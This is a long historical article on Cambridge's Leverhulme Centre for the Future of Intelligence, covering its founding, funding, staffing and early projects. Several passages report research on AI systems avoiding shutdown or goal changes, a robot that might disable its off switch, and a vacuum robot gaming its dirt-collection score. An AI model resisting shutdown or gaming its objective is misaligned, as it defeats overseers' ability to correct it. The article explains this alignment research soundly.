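# The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and its move from long-term AI risk toward AI ethics and the humanities

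## The centre and the debates it was founded in

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) is a research centre at the University of Cambridge that studies what artificial intelligence (AI) is, how it affects people now and what it might do later. It opened in October 2016. Huw Price wrote in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, an introduction for philosophers of science, that its core funding was a ten-year grant of £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research.

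Price, a Cambridge philosopher, was the first academic director. Stephen Cave later directed the centre. He took a philosophy doctorate at Cambridge and then spent nearly a decade in the British Foreign Office, according to the London Speaker Bureau. Cave is now academic director and Rachel Adams, founder of the Global Centre on AI Governance, is executive director, according to the notice *Dr Rachel Adams* from the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH). ITH has housed CFI since November 2023, alongside the Centre for Human-Inspired AI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

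CFI grew out of CSER, where academics study threats to human survival. In December 2015, CSER's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* that the new centre would have the long-term safety of AI at its core, though with a broader remit than CSER's. Ten years later, its reputation rests largely on AI ethics and on studies of AI in culture. It is hard to tell whether the centre really drifted, as some people would say, and if so, how far and whether the ten-year limit on its funding had much to do with it. This is partly because its remit was broad from the start.

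### Risk, ethics and the humanities

Long-term AI risk means possible large-scale harms, up to human extinction, from AI much more capable than today's. The worst of these are existential risks, which Ó hÉigeartaigh defined in an interview with the Templeton World Charity Foundation as threats that might wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically shrink its prospects.

One research question from this field is whether anyone can build a very capable machine that will let its operators switch it off. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) argued that a system which picks whatever actions best complete its task will tend to avoid being shut down or having its goals changed, because either would stop it from pursuing the task. This tendency does not depend on a survival instinct. Researchers call a system without it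 "corrigible", and try to design goals or decision procedures that would produce one.

AI ethics is the study of the moral and social questions that AI raises. In practice it mostly deals with systems already in use, and its main topics are bias, transparency and accountability. A typical question is who should be held responsible when a self-driving car kills someone. Russell and colleagues pointed out that the law could handle this badly. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers might face 20,000 lawsuits and get no credit for the lives saved. Other researchers in the field ask whether a program that sorts loan or job applications treats groups of people fairly, and whether rejected applicants can find out why they were rejected.

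Humanities scholars who study AI usually study people. A literary scholar may ask why robots in fiction so often rebel, and whether those plots affect what engineers try to build or ministers try to regulate. A historian may ask how earlier generations measured intelligence, and whom they ranked at the bottom. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists history, literary studies, media studies and design alongside machine learning and engineering in its *About the project*. Its topics include feminist AI and "pluriversal" design, which makes room for more than one culture's view of the world.

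On its home page, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence quotes two well-known supporters with different concerns about AI. The physicist Stephen Hawking said that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. The AI pioneer Margaret Boden warned that AI's limitations are dangerous if people use it uncritically.

People in the field often divide all this into "long-term" and "near-term". *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, a 2020 paper, argues that the two labels are ambiguous, that researchers use them inconsistently, and that they capture the real differences in priorities poorly. For example, someone may care about today's systems because of how they affect people now, or because rules made today will still apply to future systems. An apparent shift in CFI's work from one category to the other may therefore reflect how the work was labelled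 rather than a change in priorities.

### Value alignment

Value alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually want, best shows the overlap. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his colleagues borrowed an example from the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. An owner tells a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can also empty its dirt container, so it repeatedly sucks up the dirt and dumps it back on the floor, scoring higher each time. The robot is following its instruction to collect dirt, but the owner wanted a clean floor.

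Rewriting the instruction fixes the vacuum cleaner, but the problem is more general. In a statement that AI Impacts reproduced in *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*, Russell considered a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. The system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because nothing in the objective limits them. For example, a car whose only objective is a short journey may drive in a way that makes its passengers sick. If people care about one of the omitted variables, the result may be terrible. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

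Engineers can prove that a program meets a formal requirement, but they cannot prove that the requirement itself is desirable, because "desirable" has no separate formal definition. Russell and colleagues therefore became interested in systems that learn what people value. One method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes someone's behaviour and infers the preferences that would explain it. Writing for Edge, Russell imagined machines that would question people at length and explore their literature and history before doing anything serious. He thought this would turn moral philosophy into a key industry sector, which suggested a possible role for the humanities even in the technical side of the long-term agenda.

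Russell and colleagues include the vacuum cleaner example in their short-term priorities. They return to the same problem in their long-term priorities, but with more powerful machines, where failure would do more harm.

### Cambridge, Oxford and Puerto Rico, 2012–2015

In the summer of 2011 Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Price (2013) recalled in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price was struck that someone with such a practical career took the risk so seriously. He introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, the astronomer and former president of the Royal Society, and in November 2012 the three proposed CSER.

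The University of Cambridge published Price and Tallinn's argument with the announcement. It starts from the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". Brains show that matter can think in a space the size of a skull. Computing power was rising steeply, and they thought it irresponsible to assume that it would never reach that level. A machine cleverer than humans would not have to be hostile to endanger them. Price said that gorillas are dying out because humans control the environment to suit themselves.

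The middle step of the argument is the weakest. The fact that brains think shows that machine intelligence is possible, but not when it might arrive, and growth in computing power does not by itself provide a design for a mind. Price and Tallinn conceded the uncertainty but argued that, given the stakes, somebody should try to resolve it. Price added that when serious people avoid a risk because it sounds like science fiction, they make it worse, and that an old university could help by making the subject respectable.

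In 2014 Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), published *Superintelligence*. He argued that a highly intelligent machine could pursue almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and resist interference. Together, these claims imply that a superintelligent system could be disastrous even if nobody built it to do harm. Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, credits the book with galvanising the debate on AI safety.

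The subject still lacked the involvement of mainstream AI researchers. That changed, at least in part, at a meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a young non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, ran the meeting with support from Tallinn and CSER. *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the institute's account, lists half a day each on AI and the economy, on how and when human-level AI might arrive, on whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction", and on law and ethics. The organisers kept the press out, and nobody could share a speaker's remarks without permission. Founders of the AI company DeepMind attended, along with economists, lawyers and Elon Musk. Price, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Bostrom, Russell and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London were also there, and all five were named in the announcement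 of CFI later that year.

An open letter followed, calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". More than 70 people had signed by 11 January, including all three founders of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The total later passed 8,000. The Future of Life Institute (2015) reported a $10 million gift from Musk for a research programme.

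The research priorities behind the letter are the best guide to what its supporters agreed on, which was a good deal less than "AI may kill everyone". The short-term list covers unemployment, inequality, liability, autonomous weapons, privacy and professional ethics, and then four technical topics:

- verification, or proving that a system meets its specification
- validity, or whether the specification was the right one
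- security against deliberate manipulation
- human control once the system is running

The long-term list repeats the same four technical topics for much more capable machines. Russell and colleagues justified it by analogy with home insurance, writing that a modest investment makes sense even if the chance of human-level AI is not high, as long as it is more than negligible. They recalled that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

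This is a reasonable argument for spending something, but it does not establish how much, or how a centre should divide its positions between the long term and liability law. Opinion among AI researchers did not settle the question either. Russell and colleagues themselves quoted a 2008–09 expert panel that had reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion but still wanted more research. In Cambridge, the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) published a post on the letter that focused on jobs, car accidents and weapons. It put human-level AI decades or even centuries away, which helps to explain why people called the problem "long-term".

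### A centre is not a department

CFI began with a grant that had an end date, whereas a university department teaches degrees and has many academics in permanent posts paid for from the university's regular income. Its first leaders had chairs elsewhere in Cambridge, Price in philosophy and his deputy Zoubin Ghahramani in information engineering. Most of the researchers under them were to be postdocs, people with a doctorate who have not yet found a permanent job, on contracts that end after a set number of years unless somebody finds new money. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the grant to create about ten of these posts and hoped to build longer-lasting funding on top of it. In *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, the University of Cambridge still asks donors and companies to help provide the resources for the centre's research.

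Some of the centre's work was done outside Cambridge by "spokes", partner groups at Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. The Oxford Martin School announced in *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) that FHI and its parent would be the main Oxford partners. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, teams at FHI and Berkeley led its project on value alignment. The Future of Life Institute reported that Russell's Berkeley group received a separate grant of over $5.5 million in 2016 from the Open Philanthropy Project, an American funder. FHI closed in April 2024. A centre built like this can change character without anyone deciding that it should, as contracts end, partners close or outgrow the partnership, and new funders want different work.

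### What would count as a change of emphasis

Five kinds of evidence bear on the question, and each can mislead. Mission wording is the easiest to compare across the years, but also the easiest to change. In his early statement of the mission, Price referred to making "the best of the opportunities" of AI and did not mention catastrophe, although value alignment was among the projects he went on to describe. A reader who relied on the wording alone would conclude that the centre had never cared much about risk.

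The list of projects is better evidence, provided one knows which projects had people working on them. Staffing is therefore a third sign, including who held the posts, in which disciplines, and who replaced them when they left. Funding is a fourth, because if a new grant pays only for work on, say, gender and AI, the centre will do more of that work whatever its directors think of superintelligence. Publications, the fifth, show what people finished, but they appear years after the decisions behind them. Raw counts also favour computer scientists, who write many short papers, over literary scholars, who may spend the same years on one book. Some papers, such as a study of autonomous weapons, are about both ethics and catastrophe.

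Research on culture may also have grown without displacing research on risk. If it doubled while research on risk stayed the same size, the centre's emphasis changed but no risk research was lost. If the risk researchers left and nobody replaced them, the centre lost that research. Either comparison needs a starting point, and the choice affects the result because the centre promised in the 2015 bid differed slightly from the one that opened in 2016.

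## The bid and the Leverhulme grant, 2014–2016

On 10 December 2014, just over three weeks before the Puerto Rico meeting, the Leverhulme Trust announced a competition for new research centres, each to receive up to £10 million over ten years. Applicants chose their own subject, which had to be "a topic of significance to contemporary societies", according to the *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015). The Trust wanted "bold, 'disruptive' thinking" that could transform a field, and it hoped the centres would combine disciplines in new ways.

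Each university could lead only one bid, so Cambridge had to choose AI over anything else its academics might have proposed. A university research officer described this kind of selection in *Picking Winners* (2015). At the officer's university, ten groups came forward, a panel from several faculties chose one, and the officer sent condolences to the other nine. The Trust's guidelines were "somewhat scant", and academics kept asking what "disruptive thinking" meant. When the officer phoned the Trust, its staff were surprised by the question and said they meant something out of the ordinary that would change how people think and work.

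The officer also reported a stricter condition, that no equivalent centre could exist anywhere in the world. The Oxford Martin School had set up FHI in 2005 and described it as the world's largest institute working on the prospect of smarter-than-human AI. Cambridge already had CSER, so a bid for another centre on catastrophic risk would have looked like a copy of one or both. But nobody had yet built a centre that covered both the benefits and the risks of AI, over the next few years and the next century. The University of Cambridge (2016) later advertised CFI as the first of its kind on those grounds. The breadth of the plan therefore made tactical sense, although Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh did not give this as a reason when they announced it.

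### Whether the Trust required the humanities

The Trust's later rules might suggest that CFI had to include the humanities. C2D3's *Restricted Call*, a Cambridge notice about a later round, tells applicants to integrate the social sciences and humanities and not to frame their bids mainly in terms of the physical and life sciences. The 2021 round had the same clause, according to Bournemouth University's *Leverhulme Research Centres internal expressions of interest* (2020). For the 2024 round, Bournemouth told its staff that the arts, humanities and social sciences should lead the bids.

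The Trust seems to have added this requirement after CFI won its grant. In a newsletter summary from January 2015, it asked only for "a range of disciplinary perspectives" and did not mention the humanities. The full guidance might have gone further, but the wording of the second competition makes this unlikely. According to the University of Oxford's *Leverhulme Research Centres 2018 funding round*, the Trust hoped that new bids would "fold the social sciences and humanities more authentically into the mix". The Trust explained that many first-round proposals had drawn on several disciplines, but mostly from a scientific starting point.

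The list of first-round winners fits that complaint. Besides CFI, the Trust chose centres for forensic science at Dundee, the design of functional materials at Liverpool and climate change mitigation at Sheffield. CFI was the only one led by a philosopher. If the Trust did not require the humanities, the applicants chose to include them in the Cambridge bid.

### CSER and CRASSH

The applicants did not all describe that choice the same way. Ó hÉigeartaigh announced the grant in *New Leverhulme Centre on the future of AI* (2015), a post on a forum for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long supported research on existential risk. He wrote that "us at CSER" had developed the proposal. CSER's own notice credited CSER and CRASSH, Cambridge's humanities research centre. Trinity College, Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures*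 also credited both with "pivotal roles". In a fundraising brochure, CRASSH (2021) described itself as the home of the early research that became CFI.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. CRASSH's brochure presents CSER alongside its own projects, so the same work could count as CSER's or as CRASSH's, depending on who was writing. Price thanked CRASSH in particular, saying that a proposal combining people from four universities and many disciplines would have been impossible without its "vision and expertise". He seems to be crediting CRASSH with helping to assemble a very broad team, and perhaps with persuading a funder that the team made sense. His remark does not show that CRASSH's scholars put their own research topics into the bid.

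CSER contributed the proposal's subject. According to the University of Cambridge (2015), the proposal was developed with Ó hÉigeartaigh, who linked it directly to the agenda from Puerto Rico. He also wanted talented people to be able to expect lasting careers in the field, and thought ten years of funding would be a big step towards that.

The new centre was to be separate from CSER but work closely with it. When it opened, it belonged to Cambridge's School of Arts and Humanities, and applicants for the post of executive director had to send their questions to the School's secretary.

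### One plan, several descriptions

Cambridge announced the award on 3 December 2015. The university promised to explore the opportunities and challenges of AI, "both short and long term", but the announcement emphasised the long term. It began with the possibility that people would build human-level AI this century and that such machines might then become much more intelligent than humans. It quoted Russell's view that this would be "the biggest event in human history". The announcement mentioned autonomous weapons and drones once, along with the responsible development of technology, but did not mention bias, privacy or jobs.

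Ó hÉigeartaigh described the plan at least three times that week. For the Future of Life Institute, he wrote that the centre would have the long-term safe and beneficial development of AI "at its core" and a broader remit than CSER's. For the effective altruists, he wrote the same sentence but called the remit "slightly broader". In the university's announcement, he said the centre would build on CSER's work on risk and "place those concerns in a broader context".

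The word "slightly" may not mean much, since he could have cut it from one version for style. But he had a reason to reassure the effective altruists, whom he thanked at the end of the post for their money and ideas, while the university was writing for the general public and had no need to reassure them.

In Ó hÉigeartaigh's two longer versions, the extra breadth has two parts. One is "some near-term challenges", with lethal autonomous weapons as the only example. The other is a set of "longer-term philosophical and practical issues" that would arise if people developed AI more intelligent than humans. So a good deal of what he added to CSER's agenda was about the distant future. On his account, CFI would ask more kinds of questions about advanced AI and spend some of its time on present-day systems.

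The Leverhulme Trust, which funded the centre, gave the shortest description of it. Its director, Gordon Marshall, wrote in the January 2016 newsletter that CFI would "develop a new interdisciplinary research field on the long-term impacts of artificial intelligence" (Leverhulme Trust, 2016). Marshall had no need to please people worried about existential risk, so his statement is useful evidence that the Trust thought it was funding research on AI's long-term impacts.

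"Impacts" is a much broader word than "risks". It would also cover machines gradually taking over most paid work or changing how people thought about their own minds, which historians or sociologists might study better than computer scientists. Marshall did not mention safety. Trinity College and Ian Goldin, the director of the Oxford Martin School, also used the phrase "long-term impacts". More people agreed on the time scale than on making disaster prevention the centre's main aim.

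Bostrom welcomed the grant as a way to "significantly further scale up our own research" at FHI, which already had a programme on very capable machines. The Trust, however, had advertised for something that did not yet exist. The grant could satisfy both Bostrom and the Trust as long as FHI did its usual work within a new partnership.

By October 2016 Cambridge's publicity had changed a little. The university now promised work on the regulation of autonomous weapons, responsible innovation, transparent algorithms and the effects of AI on democracy. The last two had not appeared in the announcement ten months earlier. The list did not include the safety of very capable machines, even though value alignment was to be one of the centre's projects. The change came six months before Ó hÉigeartaigh expected research posts to begin, so it cannot have been a response to the researchers' findings.

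A job advert is a better guide to what a centre wants done than a press release, because press officers tend to pick topics that readers will recognise. An advert from the same week, which a reading group reposted on its blog as *Job* (2016), was for a researcher on human and nonhuman intelligence to join a project led by the philosopher Marta Halina that drew on psychology, neuroscience and robotics. The stated purpose of mapping the possible kinds of intelligence was to predict the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person can, and to assess its benefits and risks. In the autumn of 2016 the centre was still justifying even its less obviously risk-related work by pointing to advanced AI.

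### The four universities

Price and Ghahramani led the partnership from Cambridge. Bostrom led the spoke at Oxford, Shanahan the one at Imperial and Russell the one at Berkeley. All five were seriously interested in machines that might match human intelligence, but they had different backgrounds. Price and Bostrom were philosophers. Ghahramani worked on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve by finding patterns in data. Shanahan worked on cognitive robotics, which uses robots to study how thinking works.

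The Centre's work also covered present-day AI systems from the start. Adrian Weller, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, led its ethics project on trust and transparency. The Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller involved with the Centre for the Future* (2016) connected the project to his general interest in the social implications of AI.

Bostrom and Russell had made two of the best-known cases for taking long-term risk seriously, but neither worked in Cambridge. The arts and humanities school did not depend on partners elsewhere, so if the spokes weakened, CFI would lose more of its expertise on risk than in the humanities. CSER reduced this danger because its researchers were in Cambridge, but they belonged to a separate centre with its own work.

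### Stephen Cave's appointment

Ó hÉigeartaigh called hiring an executive director the "first priority" and expected the post to be very influential. In its advert, *Senior Research Associate*, the University of Cambridge asked for a doctorate in a relevant subject and enough technical skill and background "to engage credibly with academics and technologists in AI and computer science".

On 4 July 2016 the university told its staff that it had appointed Stephen Cave, under the headline *Award winning writer will oversee Artificial Intelligence research collaboration* (2016). His philosophy doctorate easily met the first requirement. Whether he met the second is harder to judge, since someone can talk credibly with engineers without being one. His experience as a diplomat was an obvious advantage in a job that involved four universities, several companies and the government. Still, the university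 could have chosen a computer scientist instead of a writer.

Cave's appointment in 2016 made it easier for CFI to develop research on culture, but it does not explain why the centre would do less on risk. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Stephen Cave* records that he went on to co-edit *AI Narratives*, *Imagining AI* and *Feminist AI*, but the first of these came out in 2020, so the people who appointed him could not have hired him for these books. He also shared charge of the centre with Huw Price, a co-founder of CSER, who was academic director for its first five years. Price held that post until October 2021 and then continued to chair the centre's strategy group, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Huw Price*.

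### The launch

CFI opened on 19 October 2016 in Cambridge's David Attenborough Building, with Stephen Hawking as the main speaker. The university printed his short speech in full in *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. He began by joking that people spend a lot of time studying history, which is mostly "the history of stupidity", so he was glad that somebody was studying the future of intelligence instead.

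Hawking then argued that there is no deep difference between what a brain and a computer can achieve, so computers could in theory match human intelligence and exceed it. His premise implies that computers could match human intelligence, but the claim that they could exceed it needs a further reason, because two things can be alike in kind without either being able to surpass the other. The university gave a possible reason in its own introduction. Biology limits a brain's memory and the speed of its chemistry, and a machine would not have those limits.

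He then described what might go right. AI might help to undo the damage that industrialisation had done to nature, and people would surely aim to use it to end disease and poverty. Against this he set four dangers:

- powerful autonomous weapons
- new ways for a few people to oppress the many
- great disruption to the economy
- an AI that develops "a will of its own", in conflict with ours

Only the last of these four dangers requires a machine with something close to general intelligence. Newspapers could have covered the first three in stories about existing technology, and researchers in AI ethics were already working on all three. Hawking also described the fourth less precisely than Russell and his colleagues had. In their account, a badly chosen goal is enough to make a machine dangerous, even if it has no will of its own.

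Margaret Boden, who sat on the advisory board, warned about AI's limitations the same evening, although she was enthusiastic about what it could do for social problems and the study of the mind. Her concern implied different research priorities from Hawking's. A centre should study how to control machines if the main problem is that they may become too capable, but if people trust limited machines too much, it should study those people and the institutions that buy and use the machines.

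Price called the creation of machine intelligence "a once-in-a-planet's-lifetime event", which puts him closer to Hawking. But The Long and Short's *'Every aspect of our lives will be transformed'* (2016) reported the centre's stated aim in the same hopeful wording as Price's mission statement. Martin Rees, another co-founder of CSER, joined Boden on the advisory board. The centre planned to begin with seven projects over three years.

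### What the bid left open

Nothing in these plans prevented CFI from becoming a centre mainly for ethics and the humanities. The university had promised work on the short term, and the Trust had asked for new combinations of disciplines. Halina's advert asked candidates to propose a direction for their research in a covering letter of up to 1,500 words, so the centre's agenda would also depend partly on who applied.

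CSER also gave CFI more freedom to move towards other subjects. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Bostrom were setting up another Oxford–Cambridge collaboration, the Strategic AI Research Centre, with a grant from the Future of Life Institute. CFI's staff could therefore reasonably believe that colleagues nearby were working on catastrophic risk.

But the founders do not appear to have planned the particular change that followed. In their announcements they listed computer scientists, philosophers, social scientists and cognitive scientists, but did not mention robots in fiction, gender, race or the legacy of empire. They seem to have thought of the humanities mainly as philosophy, especially the philosophy of mind and of value, which bears directly on what an intelligent machine would be and what goals it should have.

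The university listed what the centre would cover. Ó hÉigeartaigh also ranked the topics, with long-term safety at the core and autonomous weapons as an example of the surrounding work. A centre that later worked mostly on the ethics of existing systems would still fit the university's list but would reverse his ranking, so whether CFI seems to have drifted from its remit depends on which account is cited.

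## The first projects and their regrouping into programmes, 2016–2020

When CFI opened in October 2016, its website listed six projects, according to Business Insider's *Stephen Hawking hailed a new AI research centre*. They covered value alignment, autonomous weapons, policy and responsible innovation, agents and persons, science and value, and kinds of intelligence. CFI also had Weller's project on trust and transparency, and its projects on horizon-scanning and on politics and democracy had leaders from 2016. Cave told Business Insider that the core team had about 15 people and that he was recruiting about 12 postdocs for the first year, some of whom would work outside Cambridge.

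Most of these projects are now in *Completed Projects*, an archive on the centre's website. The dates below come mainly from that archive.

| Project | Leaders or main researchers | End of their roles |
|---|---|---|
| Value alignment | Teams at FHI and Berkeley | No date given |
| Agents and persons | Huw Price, Karina Vold | 2020 (Vold) |
| Autonomous weapons | None listed | No date given |
| Policy and responsible innovation | None listed | No date given |
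| Horizon-scanning | Andrew Snyder-Beattie | 2019 |
| Politics and democracy | David Runciman | March 2020 |
| Science and value | Anna Alexandrova, Stephen John | March 2020 |
| Trust and transparency | Adrian Weller | Continued in a later programme |

These dates are for people's roles, so the research itself may have stopped earlier or carried on for a while afterwards.

### Value alignment at Oxford

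CFI's partners did the technical work on value alignment. Some of the work at FHI concerned reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. FHI's researchers wanted to build "interruptible" agents, which would not resist being shut down, and "active" agents, which incur a penalty each time they observe their reward.

The second idea is useful because people have limited time to rate a machine's work, so the machine should request a rating only when it is worth having. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) studied how an agent could work out a rating's value. The exact calculation is intractable even in a very simple setting, where the agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown rewards, so they proposed and tested rules of thumb.

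Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) reported a more fundamental result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They thanked the Leverhulme Trust and two other funders for their support. They did not name CFI, but Stuart Armstrong worked at FHI and Sören Mindermann did the research there, so the Leverhulme money probably came through CFI's grant.

Their subject was inverse reinforcement learning. People do not always do what is best for them, so a machine that observes a person's behaviour has to infer both the person's reward function, *R*, and their planner, *p*. The reward function gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner turns those values into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. The machine observes only the behaviour, π, and searches for a pair that fits it, so that *p*(*R*) = π.

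For example, suppose that someone buys cake instead of fruit every evening. At least five explanations fit:

| Value of cake | Value of fruit | How the person chooses | What a helpful robot should buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the higher value | Cake |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the lower value | Fruit |
| 0 | 0 | Buys cake whatever the values are | Either |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | Impulse adds 0.5 to cake, then takes the higher value | Fruit |
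| −0.2 | −0.6 | Reverses both signs, then chooses as in the row above | Cake |

The fourth explanation, in which someone would be better off with fruit but gives in to temptation, is the one most people would recognise. All five predict cake every evening, though, so the robot couldn't tell them apart even after years of watching.

The robot cannot guarantee a small loss either. If the true values might be anything from −1 to 1, a robot that always buys cake could lose 2 every evening, because cake might be worth −1 and fruit 1. A robot that tosses a coin could lose 1 on average, and no other rule has a better worst case. This is an instance of a general theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann took from earlier work. Whatever a machine does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

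In such cases scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. Suppose that the shortest program describing everything a person does takes 1,000 bits. Applying a planner to its reward function reproduces the behaviour, and that step might take 10 more bits, so no explanation that fits can be shorter than about 990. The first three explanations in the table need little more than the behaviour and a short rule, perhaps 1,020 bits in all, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The fifth is only two minus signs longer than the fourth, although its values are the opposite.

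The fourth explanation would be much longer for a real person, because it must include the size of every bias. Armstrong and Mindermann gave the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay. In one experiment the number was the last digits of people's social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If details like these add 200 bits, Occam's razor will favour the absurd explanations over the sensible one.

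They proved that the absurd explanations are nearly as simple as possible, given a reasonable programming language. They conjectured, but did not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex. Their evidence was that people disagree about what counts as rational, both within and between cultures, and that nobody has found a simple rule for separating a person's values from their mistakes despite thousands of years of trying.

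So a machine needs some assumptions about what people value, or how they go wrong, that it cannot get from watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann compared this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. They did not think the problem was hopeless, since people constantly judge one another's motives and often agree, which suggests that people share such assumptions. Finding those assumptions would take philosophers and psychologists as well as engineers, so even this very technical part of CFI's early research led back to questions about human values.

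### Berkeley and the off switch

Russell's group at Berkeley had begun working on value alignment before CFI opened. In June 2016, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined it as a game between a human and a robot. Both players are rewarded according to the human's reward function, which only the human knows at first. The human therefore has a reason to teach, and the robot has a reason to ask questions rather than only watch the human.

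The group then applied the idea to shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while its owner decides whether to press the off switch.

Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, an owner who always judges correctly will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is 6 more than acting at once. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone if it knows that it might be wrong and that the owner can tell, even if it has no special respect for the owner.

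Real owners make mistakes. If this one makes the wrong choice in a fraction *e* of cases, waiting is worth 7 − 13*e*, and it is still better than acting at once if *e* is below about 46%. But a robot that is 99% sure the action is good expects 9.7 from acting at once, so it will wait only if the owner is wrong less than about 2% of the time. Sometimes people would want a robot to act without waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

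The danger is a robot that is confident but wrong, and its designers cannot avoid this by making it as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. The game also assumes that the owner's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the owner wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that if there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

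The group soon studied what happens when a robot is wrong about what its owner wants. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot that receives a series of orders, infers what its owner wants, and sometimes disobeys. Such a robot can do better than one that always obeys, because it can correct the owner's mistakes. But if its model leaves out something the owner cares about, it disobeys too often and may do worse than an obedient one. Including things the owner doesn't care about does much less harm. Milli and colleagues concluded that, for now, designers should make robots err on the side of obedience.

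The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) lists *The Off-Switch Game* among Russell's publications on its profile page for him. The paper acknowledges five funders, none of them the Leverhulme Trust, so CFI can claim a connection with the research but probably did not fund it.

Most of the money at Berkeley came from Open Philanthropy's five-year grant of 2016 to set up Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Open Philanthropy recorded that Russell already had about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $280,000 from an American defence research agency. TerraSwarm's *PI Pieter Abeel Co-Principal Investigator for New Center for Human-Compatible Aritificial Intelligence* (2016) confirms that Leverhulme money would also support the new centre. The Leverhulme grant came to about $150,000 a year, compared with $1.1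 million a year from Open Philanthropy.

Russell thought that the Berkeley centre could spend up to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Seven other professors at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan joined as investigators or collaborators. Open Philanthropy wanted AI safety to have an academic home at a major university, where researchers could build careers in the subject. This was very close to what Ó hÉigeartaigh had hoped CFI would provide. Alignment research in the partnership therefore grew, but mostly in California, under the Berkeley centre's name and with funding from Open Philanthropy.

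### The other early projects

According to the Centre's *Agents and Persons*, Price and the philosopher Karina Vold asked whether companies and nations, which also act without being individual people, could serve as models for understanding machines. They also asked whether some machines might become persons, with interests and rights of their own. These questions mattered for safety because a tool might be easier to control, while a machine designed as a moral agent might look after people better. Another strand of the work concerned how AI would affect people's sense of themselves, including through changes to work.

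The last strand, on long-term risk, was about whether anyone can be sure that a machine able to rewrite its own software will keep its goals. If not, solving value alignment once would not be enough. Price connected this question with an old puzzle about whether people can predict their own choices while they are still making them.

Snyder-Beattie, who led the horizon-scanning project, was also FHI's director of research. The project was supposed to map possible breakthroughs in AI and their consequences, so that other researchers at CFI would know what to work on. According to CFI, participants would look for the questions on which experts disagreed most and bring in people who were sceptical about AI. This was a sensible precaution because the centre's leaders all took the prospect of very capable machines seriously.

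The autonomous weapons project was supposed to bring together people concerned with military AI and experts in international law and the history of arms control. In 2017 a group of government experts took up the subject at the United Nations for the first time. The Centre described the project mainly as a way of connecting people, so it might have produced few publications even if it went well. The project also connected present-day law with long-term risk, because military demand was a strong incentive to develop more capable AI.

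The policy and responsible innovation project had the most direct link with Puerto Rico. It started from the open letter, which CFI took as a sign that the industry could develop a culture of "safety and benefits". In *Artificial intelligence governance, ethics and foresight*, the University of Cambridge later credited the centre's research and lobbying with persuading governments and companies around the world to improve how they govern AI. Universities have an incentive to make such claims about their own research, and it is difficult to know what governments would have done without the centre's work.

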